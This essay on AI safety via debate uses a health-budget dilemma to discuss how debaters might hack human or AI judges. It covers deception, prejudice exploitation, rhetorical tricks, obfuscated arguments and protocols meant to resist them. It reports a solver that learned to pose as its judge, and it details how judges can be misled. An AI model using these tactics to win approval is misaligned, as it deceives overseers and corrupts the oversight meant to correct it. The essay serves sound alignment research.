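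400 + 40w(y − 10) > 1,000, or w > 15 / (y − 10)

The threshold for w falls from 0.75 at 30 years to 0.5 at 40 years. A judge who chooses A at 30 years and B at 40 is treating a later year as worth between half and three quarters of an earlier one. The test cannot show whether this is right, but a judge who chooses B at 30 years and A at 40 has made a mistake, because no value of w supports both choices.

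Each person should see only one version, because anyone who saw both illnesses would notice the difference and could make their answers match on purpose. The researchers would compare groups, as in the résumé experiment, and repeat the comparison with no assistance, with a single adviser and with a debate.

Suppose that, without assistance, 60% of judges fund B when its patients have heart disease and 45% when they have drug addictions. After a debate, the figures are 58% and 54%, so the gap falls from 15 points to 4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study would need around 635 people in each of the four groups, or about 2,500 in total. That is five times the number of human judgements in the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, and it covers only one row of the table.

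Before running the test, the authority should also train the debaters to win against these judges, or against a judge model based on them. It should then add debates in which one side is told to exploit the patients' addiction without mentioning it. If the gap stays small even then, the result is more informative than one from debaters who never tried.

The researchers have to decide which details are irrelevant before they see any verdicts. Some people think it matters how old a patient is, whether the patient's own choices contributed to the illness, or whether the patient's district lost the last three funding decisions. The researchers can vary these details too and report how much each one changes the verdict, but they should not count those changes as errors.

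## Deception in debates and the judge's biases

Swapping one illness for another in the health authority's question can reveal that judges are prejudiced. A debater that trained with those judges may already have found the prejudice and learned to win by exploiting it, perhaps without saying anything false.

### What deception means when the question is moral

Deceiving someone about a fact means leading them to believe something untrue. People may not agree about what is true on a moral question, but a debater can still mislead the judge in several ways. In the following examples, Alice again defends programme A and Bob defends programme B.

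| Deception | Example | Can the opponent expose it? | What depends on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false factual claim | Bob says that all of B's patients complete treatment, when 40% drop out | Yes, by citing the trial report | Very little |
| A moral claim the debater does not believe | Bob says that only total life-years matter, although the model denies this when asked directly | Only with access to what Bob believes | Whether the argument is good, whoever makes it |
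| A selective account | Bob describes a young mother whom B would save and never mentions that A treats 60 more people | Yes, by adding what is missing | How much the omission matters |
| A shift in meaning | Alice gets the judge to agree that funding must be "fair", meaning free of favouritism, then calls A fair because it treats more people | Yes, by asking what "fair" means | Whether the judge sees that the conclusion no longer follows |

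Omissions are harder to judge than false facts. A debater limited to 100 words leaves out almost everything, so Alice can always complain that Bob's account is selective. The judge needs some idea of what matters to decide whether Bob has summarised the case or distorted it.

A debater's insincerity affects the verdict less than one might expect. The quality of Bob's argument for counting total life-years doesn't depend on whether he believes it, just as a lawyer can make a sound case for a client they privately think is wrong. Insincerity matters more for trust in the model, because if a debater argues for whatever the judge will accept, its arguments are a poor guide to what it would do when nobody is judging.

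Shifts in meaning have caused trouble in debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in 2019 on how people could get correct answers from experts in subjects they did not know. Dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language, according to a research agenda that Irving published in 2025 for The Alignment Project, a fund for work on AI alignment and control. Barnes and Christiano's remedy was to let debaters cross-examine a saved copy of their opponent. Irving notes that more recent experiments with human debaters had not used it. Nobody can save a copy of a person's mind, so such experiments can only test a rough version. Cross-examination would force Alice to settle on one meaning of "fair", but it would not help a judge whose own idea of fairness mixes the two meanings.

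### Misleading without meaning to

A debater does not have to intend any of this, because it gets the same reward whether the judge responded to the drop-out rate or to a confident tone. Irving and Askell point out that a system trained on human data may have no notion of truth apart from the answers people say are best. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar problem in AI safety research, where agents that are not trying to sabotage the work could still produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments.

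Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of having the better case. Irving's agenda lists sources of such errors, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It assumes that each answer has a true quality that someone could in principle know, even if the people rating it cannot see it yet. That assumption is safe for computer code but less so for the choice between A and B, where a judge who values later years of life less may not be making an error.

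A judge that is right nearly all the time can still be easy to hack. Carro and colleagues (2026) report a theoretical argument from *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. On this argument, the judge's average accuracy matters less than the worst mistake a debater can lead it into. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1 claim in 100, at random. If a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 100 related claims, there is a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them. With 500 claims, the chance is over 99%. Training gives the debater many opportunities to find such an error.

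### Belief bias, prejudice and the threshold

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, rather than by whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose Bob argues that equal needs deserve equal treatment, that patients with drug addictions have the same needs as patients with heart disease, and that they therefore deserve equal treatment. This conclusion follows, but a judge who dislikes it may call the reasoning weak. Alice then argues that people who don't value their health abandon treatment, that many patients with drug addictions abandon treatment, and that these patients therefore don't value their health. This conclusion doesn't follow, because side effects or a long journey to the clinic could also explain why they abandon treatment, but a judge who already believes it may not notice the error.

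Irving and colleagues ask whether anything Bob says could change the judge's mind if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The format makes it harder to change the judge's mind because each debate follows a single line of argument. If both debaters accept that addiction is an illness, neither will use a turn to defend that premise, and a judge who rejects it will reject whatever depends on it. Irving and colleagues expect strong debaters to try to influence belief bias. That would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to strengthen, and would do harm otherwise.

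Under Irving and Askell's threshold hypothesis, debate amplifies the judge's strengths or weaknesses. Suppose an appeal to prejudice raises Alice's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if Bob ignores it. If the judges want to be fair, Bob's objection lowers her chance by 20 points. This leaves her 10 points worse off than without the appeal, so training removes it. If the judges like having the prejudice confirmed, the objection lowers her chance by only 4 points. She still gains 6, so training makes the appeal more common. Only the judges differ between the two cases. The threshold is the point at which Bob's objection exactly cancels Alice's 10-point gain.

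Irving and Askell describe this model as only an intuition. The region between good and bad judges could be very large, or the threshold could vary so much that even strong judges fall below it on many questions. The same person might judge a dispute about drop-out rates well and one about addiction badly.

Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges partly fit the hypothesis. The researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a technology, then asked it about a more specific claim. Reading a debate raised Claude's accuracy from 91% to 93% when it started with the true belief and lowered it from 13% to 8% when it started with the false one. A single adviser had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, debate raised the accuracy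 of judges with the false belief from 4% to 20%. The researchers told judges to answer from the assigned point of view, which may explain some of Claude's resistance to correction. Among the human judges, debate corrected far more false beliefs than it created.

### Four rhetorical tricks and 369 judges

Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested human judges more directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026. They used four detective stories with known solutions. For each story, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had blamed. Each side presented facts, an argument and a rebuttal, and neither could invent evidence. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four tricks.

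| Trick | How Bob might use it for programme B | Shift towards the side using it, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on early information | He opens with "1,200 life-years" and keeps returning to it | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Logical fallacies | He says the authority must fund B or abandon people with addictions | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | He calls B "the dominant option on the efficiency frontier" | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
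| Verbosity | He adds another reason and makes every point at greater length | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |

For each story, the researchers made one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones, or 68 debates in total. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose the culprit, with a small bonus for being right. Taken together, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. No single trick had a statistically significant effect. A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59% if it used a trick and 41% if its opponent did, so switching a trick from one side to the other has about twice the effect of adding it to one side.

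This is good evidence that such tricks can work, but a poor guide to how often they do. Six language models judged each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the trick and none moved away. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never answered the trick, even though such answers are the main protection that debate offers. Because the researchers told the models which tricks to use, the experiment does not show that training would produce these tricks.

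However, training could make a debater use a trick habitually even if the trick gives only a small advantage. Suppose a debater uses a trick in 10% of its debates, the trick helps neither side when both use it, and each round of training favours behaviour in proportion to how often it wins. With an advantage of 8.6 points, the debater would use the trick in 90% of its debates after about 26 rounds.

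Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but that side spoke first in every debate on two of the stories and second in every debate on the other two. The gap may just mean that those other two stories were harder.

Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on factors such as motive. Judges have no physical evidence to cite in a debate about whose later years matter more.

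### How persuasive models have become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political views, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place, but the AI still moved people 4.1 points further. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

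In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity, so its advantage extends to what people do with their money.

Political views mix facts with values, so these results are closer to the health budget question than the detective stories are. But the persuaders argued for a set position whether or not it was right, so a larger shift in people's views could mean that they were better informed or more thoroughly misled. The conversations also resemble consultancy, because nobody argued the other side. They show how a debater might influence a judge if its opponent failed to respond.

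### An opponent who names the trick

Irving and colleagues rely first on the opponent to counter manipulation, since the opponent can win by pointing it out. In the detective debates, only 88 participants (30%) correctly identified without help which side had used a trick, so an opponent could help many of the others. Those 88 had chosen the side that used the trick 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. But the researchers asked about tricks only after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

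Evidence is mixed on whether replies help the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the weakened judge seemed to return to the mathematical details once the solver could reply to the critic. Elasky and colleagues, who did not train their debaters, found that most of the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment and that rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the verdicts. Replies may therefore matter most when one side has learned to manipulate the judge during training.

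Debaters can also abuse the remedy. If judges react strongly to accusations of manipulation, Bob can accuse Alice of exploiting prejudice when she has only cited the drop-out rate. She can answer that the figure comes from the trial report, but that leaves her fewer words to explain the contract.

### Better judges and mixed juries

The debate paper by Irving and colleagues cites psychological research on who resists belief bias, though none of it involved judges of AI debates. Stanovich and West found in 1997 that cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted resistance, and in 1999 Torrens linked resistance to the ability to imagine alternative versions of an argument's premises. Instructions can also matter, since people score higher on science tests when told to answer from what is known instead of what they believe. Banning emotional arguments might not help, because one study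 found less belief bias under strong negative emotions.

Training judges may also work. Irving and Askell point to forecasting, where brief training in probability still improved people's predictions one or two years later. They don't know whether skill at judging debates carries over from one subject to another. It would have to before judges trained on factual questions could be trusted on ethical ones.

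Testing for belief bias is useful for selecting moral judges because whether an argument is valid has a right answer, even when the ethical question does not. The health authority could show candidates valid and invalid arguments about addiction and choose people who assess the logic the same way whether or not they like the conclusion. This would find people who read arguments fairly, but it would not rule out prejudice, since someone can reason validly from a prejudiced premise.

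Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist, so that they assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before reaching a verdict. Similar procedures in courts have reduced differences between judges' decisions. But if all the debate judges undervalue patients with addictions, a checklist could make their verdicts more consistent without making them fairer.

Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined juries made up of copies of a single AI model. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models on the same test. If the errors of n judges have a correlation of ρ, the jury is worth roughly this many independent judges:

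n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Seven judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent judges, and seven with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model.

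Stronger models are better judges but still have biases. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a small Qwen3 model reversed its verdict in 32% of cases when the order of the answers changed. The MiniMax models did so in 12 to 15% of cases.

A jury of people could be more varied. Someone who has recovered from an addiction might notice a prejudice that the other jurors share. Carro and colleagues likewise found that discussion helped AI judges only in mixed panels. But if nearly everyone in a society holds the same prejudice, a representative jury will hold it too. Irving's agenda also includes the question of whether training should give less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Developers could identify these people only by using questions with known answers.

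### Shorter statements and penalties

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence for limiting the length and speed of debaters' statements. In their study, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

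With the limit, the AI still moved people's views by nearly 10 points, compared with about 14 without it. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, the result does not show which mattered more. They attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplied, and a word limit cuts true information along with false. It might stop Bob from overwhelming the judge with reasons, but it might also stop Alice from explaining why the contract prevents the authority from filling empty places.

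Irving and colleagues also suggest instructing judges to punish a debater whose opponent shows that it misled them, even if the verdict then leaves the original question unanswered. This could discourage deception even if opponents expose it only occasionally. Suppose a trick raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 58.6% when it goes unexposed, and a debater caught using it always loses. The trick no longer helps once the opponent can expose it in about 15% of debates.

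Judges may not follow the instruction to punish misleading arguments. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point that turns out to be misleading. The judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing one. On moral questions it is also unclear what to punish. A false drop-out rate is clearly misleading, but every short moral argument leaves something out. A judge who punishes omissions is likely to punish the ones that offend their own view, so the penalty would reintroduce the judge's bias.

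A penalty can also give a debater who has lied a reason to keep defending the lie. Irving and colleagues consider using a different pair of debaters for each turn, so that no debater has to defend what another said earlier. The judge would then have to score each pair of statements separately, which may be much harder than judging the whole debate. Similarly, an amateur can tell who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes.

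### Looking inside the debater

Irving and colleagues propose letting each debater see the other's internal activity. Training would treat that activity as fixed, so Alice could not learn to adjust her own internal states to manipulate Bob. Besides catching Bob in a lie about the drop-out rate, Alice might discover that he does not believe his own moral argument, which she could not learn from the debate itself.

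Judges might also use tools for interpreting a model's internal activity. Irving's agenda includes the question of whether such tools could help people decide when to trust a model, much as they use an expert's tone or confidence. But inspection can detect dishonesty only if there is some internal sign of it, and a debater that tells moving stories because stories have won before may have none. The weakness is then in the judge, and examining the debater could miss it entirely.

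### Whether training to persuade is training to deceive

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training a very capable system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous and resembles training for deception. They reply that debaters can choose what to defend, so they never have to lie, and that systems trained in other ways can also learn to fool their reward functions.

The comparison between debate and other training methods has the best support. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a solver trained without a critic learned to pose as the judge, while a solver with a critic stayed close to its best accuracy. Training for approval already rewards persuasion, and debate at least rewards someone for objecting. However, this evidence comes from mathematics, and Elasky and colleagues warn against assuming that their own debate results extend to fuzzier subjects.

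Letting debaters choose sides is a weaker defence on moral questions. It also allows them to abandon their own position to suit the judge, as models often did when they argued about moral dilemmas.

The reply also applies more to training than to later use. When someone asks the trained model for advice, it has the skills that won debates but no opponent to challenge its arguments, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations. If the judges in training were prejudiced against people with addictions, the model may use arguments that won only because of that prejudice.

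Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model through debate and another for approval alone, using the same judges. Each copy would then advise new people on the health budget without an opponent. Some people would read that programme B treats heart disease and others that it treats drug addiction, with identical forecasts and costs. If the gap in support between the two illnesses were larger with the debate-trained adviser, debate would have taught it to exploit the prejudice more effectively. A smaller gap would suggest that the opponent's objections had a lasting effect on the model.

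## Arguments too long or too tangled to check

Bob can expose an appeal to prejudice if he can say where it is. In some false arguments, though, the mistake is one step among hundreds, and neither debater can find it even though both know the conclusion is wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem while testing debate with human participants at OpenAI. The same problem occurs in an ethical argument with only 18 steps.

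### Debates about physics puzzles

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two people who understood the physics debated each puzzle, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a wrong one. The team wanted judges who knew little physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

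In the early debates, the two sides exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. These debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if an iceberg's density varied from place to place. The opponent asked what "the density varying" meant, then changed the subject with a new question.

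The team responded with a stricter format. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four short claims and objects to the other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. This made it harder for debaters to change the subject, but the short claims were often ambiguous. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, and the water spills over only if it means the ice and air together. The debater could switch meanings depending on which half the opponent attacked.

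The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question saved copies of the opponent about ten times and show the judge the most useful answer. If the copies always say "the ice alone", the debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they always say "the ice and the air", the debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If they give different answers, the debater shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE, the class of problems covered by the original theorem, to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE.

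The human debaters could only approximate this rule. If an answer surprised the opponent, they could return to where the disputed term first appeared and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could have kept going back forever.

### An error nobody can find

Cross-examination makes a dishonest debater commit to an argument, but the honest debater still has to find where the argument goes wrong. Barnes noticed this when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction it had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe squirts further. When she played the honest side, she couldn't find the flaw in that second argument.

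Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call this an obfuscated argument and give a recipe for making one. In its logical form, Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks another claim, P, that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and splits her case into two parts:

- P is true.
- If P is true, then F is true.

An "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. So if P is true, the second part of Alice's argument is wrong, and if P is false, the first part is wrong. Exactly one part is wrong, but neither debater knows which. Alice can split both parts again in a similar way, which gives her four parts with one error. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 parts and still only one error.

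An opponent who knows an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake can honestly say only that there is one somewhere. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random will find the error 1% of the time, and would need to check 900 to find it 90% of the time. If 100 of the steps were wrong, ten checks would find at least one error about 65% of the time. Debate is meant to improve on random checking by having the opponent show the judge the error, but an opponent who doesn't know where it is can only guess.

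A debater can know that an argument contains an error without knowing where it is. A computer can quickly show that a large number is not prime, yet nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors of a large enough number. A dishonest debater could therefore claim that the number has no factor below some value and none above it, and an honest one could not say which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is unusually hard. Their physics arguments had no such warning sign, although Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

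Amplification has the same weakness. A reply in the discussion below *Debate update* points out that a person can split a question into subquestions the model cannot answer. Someone would then have to examine the whole tree of subquestions to tell a good split from a bad one.

### Why judges cannot reject every long argument

A judge who refused to believe any argument too long to check would also disbelieve some honest ones, because honest arguments for non-experts are long too. An expert who reached the answer through a shortcut learned from experience has to replace that shortcut with steps a layperson can follow. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments about physics puzzles, and each had about 30 claims even with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano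 thought was probably an unreasonable requirement.

A dishonest opponent can also attack a sound argument by claiming that it must contain an error somewhere. Suppose half of all 1,000-step arguments are sound and the other half contain one error. If a judge checks ten random steps of one of these arguments and finds nothing wrong, the chance that it is flawed falls only from 50% to 49.7%. Accepting all such arguments would be wrong half the time, and so would rejecting them all. A judge who always rejected them would also teach debaters never to defend a conclusion that needs a long argument.

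Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument if it is short enough for random checks to find a mistake, or robust enough that its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

### A chain of small trades

Spectrum arguments in moral philosophy pose a similar problem. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin popularized versions that begin by comparing a period of agony with a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer. The longer pain seems worse. Repeating the comparison with ever milder pains seems to show that a trivial pain, if it lasts long enough, is worse than the agony. Derek Parfit studied a related argument that starts with billions of people with excellent lives and concludes that a far larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

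The health authority could face a chain that begins with one patient who would gain 30 years of life. At each step, Alice proposes helping three times as many people, each of whom gains half as much.

| Step | People helped | Gain for each person | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 30 years | 30 years |
| 1 | 3 | 15 years | 45 years |
| 2 | 9 | 7.5 years | 67.5 years |
| 10 | 59,049 | 11 days | 1,730 years |
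| 18 | 387,420,489 | 1 hour | 44,337 years |

Each step looks like an improvement, since more people benefit and the total time gained rises by half. If every step is better than the one before, it seems to follow that giving 387 million people an extra hour each is better than giving one person 30 more years. Many people are sure this conclusion is wrong but struggle to name the step that fails. If Bob is certain that exactly one step fails but has no idea which, he has to admit that any step the judge looks at has a 94% chance of being fine.

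Discounting later years does not help Bob. If years after the first ten count half, the first patient's gain scores 20 and the three people gaining 15 years each score 37.5 in total, so the first step looks even better. To stop the chain, he would need a rule that gives large gains more than proportional weight, whereas discounting gives them less.

This case differs from the physics puzzles because all 18 steps fit on a page, so the judge gains nothing from more time to read, and because there may be no wrong step. People find it hard to imagine 387 million of anything, so their confidence that the conclusion is false may be the error. Or each step may be right and the mistake may lie in linking them. Rachels and Temkin used such arguments to question whether "better than" always carries over from one comparison to the next. Parfit later suggested that some of the comparisons are imprecise,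 which could also make linking them a mistake.

### What each verdict teaches the model

The judge could avoid the conclusion by rejecting whichever step Bob attacks. If Bob attacks step 11, the model learns that giving 59,049 people 11 days each is at least as good as giving three times as many people five days each. Hardly anyone would believe this except to avoid the conclusion, and the model might apply it to a real decision. If 18 judges all reject the conclusion but each blames a different one of the 18 steps, 17 of them accept each step. A judge model trained on their verdicts would learn to approve all 18 steps and still reject the conclusion.

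Accepting the conclusion teaches the model that a chain of plausible steps outweighs a firm moral judgement. This is good when the judgement is a prejudice, but dangerous as a general rule. A debater could defend a terrible conclusion by making the steps towards it small enough, and training would reward finding such chains.

If the judge suspends judgement, the model learns to be cautious about these arguments, which fits Irving and Askell's advice to leave contested questions open. But it also learns a way to avoid losing. Barnes and colleagues worried that dishonest debaters would delay or create confusion to force a draw, and they could easily do so with a long chain of small trades. A judge who always suspended judgement on long chains would also disregard sound arguments for unwelcome conclusions. If Bob showed in 18 careful steps that the authority's own rules discriminate against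 people with addictions, the judge would leave the rules as they are.

The judge can limit the damage from such arguments by ruling only on the choice at hand. Choosing between programmes A and B is a single trade, and the judge can make it without deciding whether the same reasoning extends to an hour each for 387 million people. A debater then gains nothing by building a chain of argument, but the model learns separate verdicts with no principle to connect them.

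### Many considerations and no decisive one

Debate works best when a disagreement narrows to one point. When Alice's case rests on many reasons, the rules can let Bob win by refuting one of them. If Alice is defending programme A, and 20 considerations of equal weight favour it while 10 favour programme B, she still has the better case after losing one of her 20.

Alice could state the whole tally and let Bob dispute it. They could then divide the list in half repeatedly until they reached a consideration that they counted differently. This works if each consideration has a fixed weight, but not if its weight depends on the other considerations, as moral holists believe.

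A rule that Barnes and Christiano adopted for a different problem may help. Some dishonest debaters made claims that were each true but misleading together, and the honest side could not correct this by attacking any single claim. Under the new rule, the judge also decides in every round which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The judge can then weigh the claims together, but only as many as fit into one round.

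One reader of their post doubted that comparing steps would settle the disputes people care about most. The reader argued that those disputes are often between worldviews that are each nearly consistent, so each side can answer every objection by drawing on other parts of its own worldview. Two debaters who disagree about whether health care should reward personal responsibility could be in this position.

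### Judgements with no short argument

An experienced nurse may sense that many of programme B's patients will drop out but be unable to say why. A model may likewise learn a pattern from its training data that it cannot break into steps. Barnes told Filan that debate is at best very inefficient at drawing out this kind of knowledge. If a debater says that a rule of thumb worked on all the data it has seen, the judge can check this only by going through the data.

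A large number of cases is not a problem in itself. If Alice overstates how many of a million past patients dropped out, and Bob knows the true number in every group, they need to halve the records only 20 times to reach one that she miscounted.

Bob's position is much weaker if he has only an overall impression. Barnes and colleagues describe how Alice could then spread a small exaggeration evenly over both halves of the data, so that neither half looks clearly wrong. Bob has to guess which half to challenge in every round. If eight of the million records are wrong, his chance of ending on one of them is about 1 in 131,000.

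Moral intuitions may work in the same way. Someone who senses that a rule is demeaning to patients may be drawing on hundreds of remembered encounters, and may be right even if they can't give a short argument. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in a claim far more often than they can write an argument that proves it to a layperson. An honest debater who relies on such a judgement will tend to lose to one with a neat argument, so training may favour answers that are easy to defend. But a judge who trusted unexplained intuitions would risk accepting prejudices, since a prejudice can feel just like experience.

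### Writing out every step

The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find an error. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, replaced this assumption with a more realistic one. They treat human judgement as an oracle, which in computer science means something that a program can consult for an answer in a single step. The debate then has three stages:

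1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever the reasoning calls for human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. If it is right, Alice wins, and if it is wrong, Bob wins.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) illustrates this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review might require a person to assess hundreds of studies for obvious flaws. In the debate, Alice predicts all the assessments, and the judge makes only the one that Bob disputes. The debate is doubly efficient because the number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is, and the honest debater needs only slightly more computing than the reasoning itself takes, even if the dishonest debater has far more.

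Bob can find the error because Alice has written everything in steps that a person could judge. For many problems, an argument written this way would be far too long to write, even if a model could reach the answer quickly by its own method. Alice could instead write a short version and expand only the part Bob disputes, but Bob may again know that something is wrong without knowing which part to expand. The 2024 post discusses letting Bob test Alice with similar questions whose answers he secretly knows, but gives examples in which he could not produce such questions.

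*Debate is efficient with your time* shows how little the judge needs to read. Alice records the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob gives the location of one mistake. For a calculation of about a million steps, the location takes 20 bits (binary digits). The judge reads those and three more bits: the result of the disputed step and the two values it was based on. The paper also proves that letting the judge check at random would not meaningfully reduce this reading. But it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where the mistake is. It leaves open whether the result holds for debaters with limited computing power and how to count questions about human values.

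Neither result helps Bob with the chain of small trades. Alice has already written out all 18 steps, so whichever one Bob chooses, the judge approves it and Alice wins. Both methods count a conclusion as correct if a person would approve every step towards it, so they would train a model to accept that an hour each for 387 million people is better than 30 years for one.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the error

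*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her case into a few claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, but does not have to say which one is wrong. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They split that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains points if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors, and later rounds count for more.

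Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice cannot reliably exploit these estimates because she doesn't know which are too high or too low. The hidden error helps Bob because Alice has to show that his doubts are misplaced, whereas in ordinary debate Bob would have to find the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, some estimator can keep her from gaining much by giving wrong answers while using only moderately more computing than she does. Each extra claim in a split multiplies their bound on the estimator's computing roughly eightfold, so Alice can make only a few claims at a time. An honest Alice can win if she knows the answers to all her claims and her case is stable, meaning that small doubts about individual claims do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.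 A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original theorem's definition of stability.

The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, not that training will find it. Guan and Hou trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on reading questions with known answers, and the models learned little in either role. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate from a larger model, the prover's claims drifted away from the question, and the estimator put almost every probability near 50%. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, but small models, short debates and unreliable scoring could also explain it. The experiment did not test hidden errors, and it gives little indication of how the models of late 2026 would do.

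### Whether moral arguments are stable

Suppose each claim in an argument has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every value of ε, the probability that its conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. A low ρ means that the argument is robust.

Suppose programme A wins if a majority of nine equally weighted considerations favour it, and six do. A loses its majority if two of the six are wrong, but not if only one is. If two are wrong, chosen at random, each of the six has a 1/3 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 3. If A instead needed all nine claims to be true, one error would be enough to defeat it. If that error were equally likely to be in any of the claims, each would have a 1/9 chance of being wrong, so ρ would be 9.

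The difference matters for training because useful feedback takes on the order of ρᵈ debates, where d is the number of levels of splitting. For three levels, that is 27 debates if ρ is 3 and 729 if ρ is 9. Splitting each claim into nine over three levels also produces 729 claims at the bottom, so with a ρ of 9 the method saves nothing over checking every one.

| Moral argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Everything depends on whether a later year is worth more than 0.75 of an earlier one | 1 |
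| Six of nine considerations favour programme A | 3 |
| Five of nine considerations favour programme A | 5 |
| Programme B is acceptable only if it breaks none of nine promises | 9 |
| All 18 trades in the chain must be improvements | 18 |

Moral arguments therefore vary widely in stability. Arguments that weigh many considerations suit this protocol better than they suit ordinary debate, but they become less stable as the balance gets closer, and people most want help with close cases. Arguments based on rights or promises are often unstable because a single violation can overturn the conclusion. The chain of trades is the least stable argument in the table, so unless developers allowed for a very high ρ, an honest Alice could not count on winning with it even if its conclusion were true.

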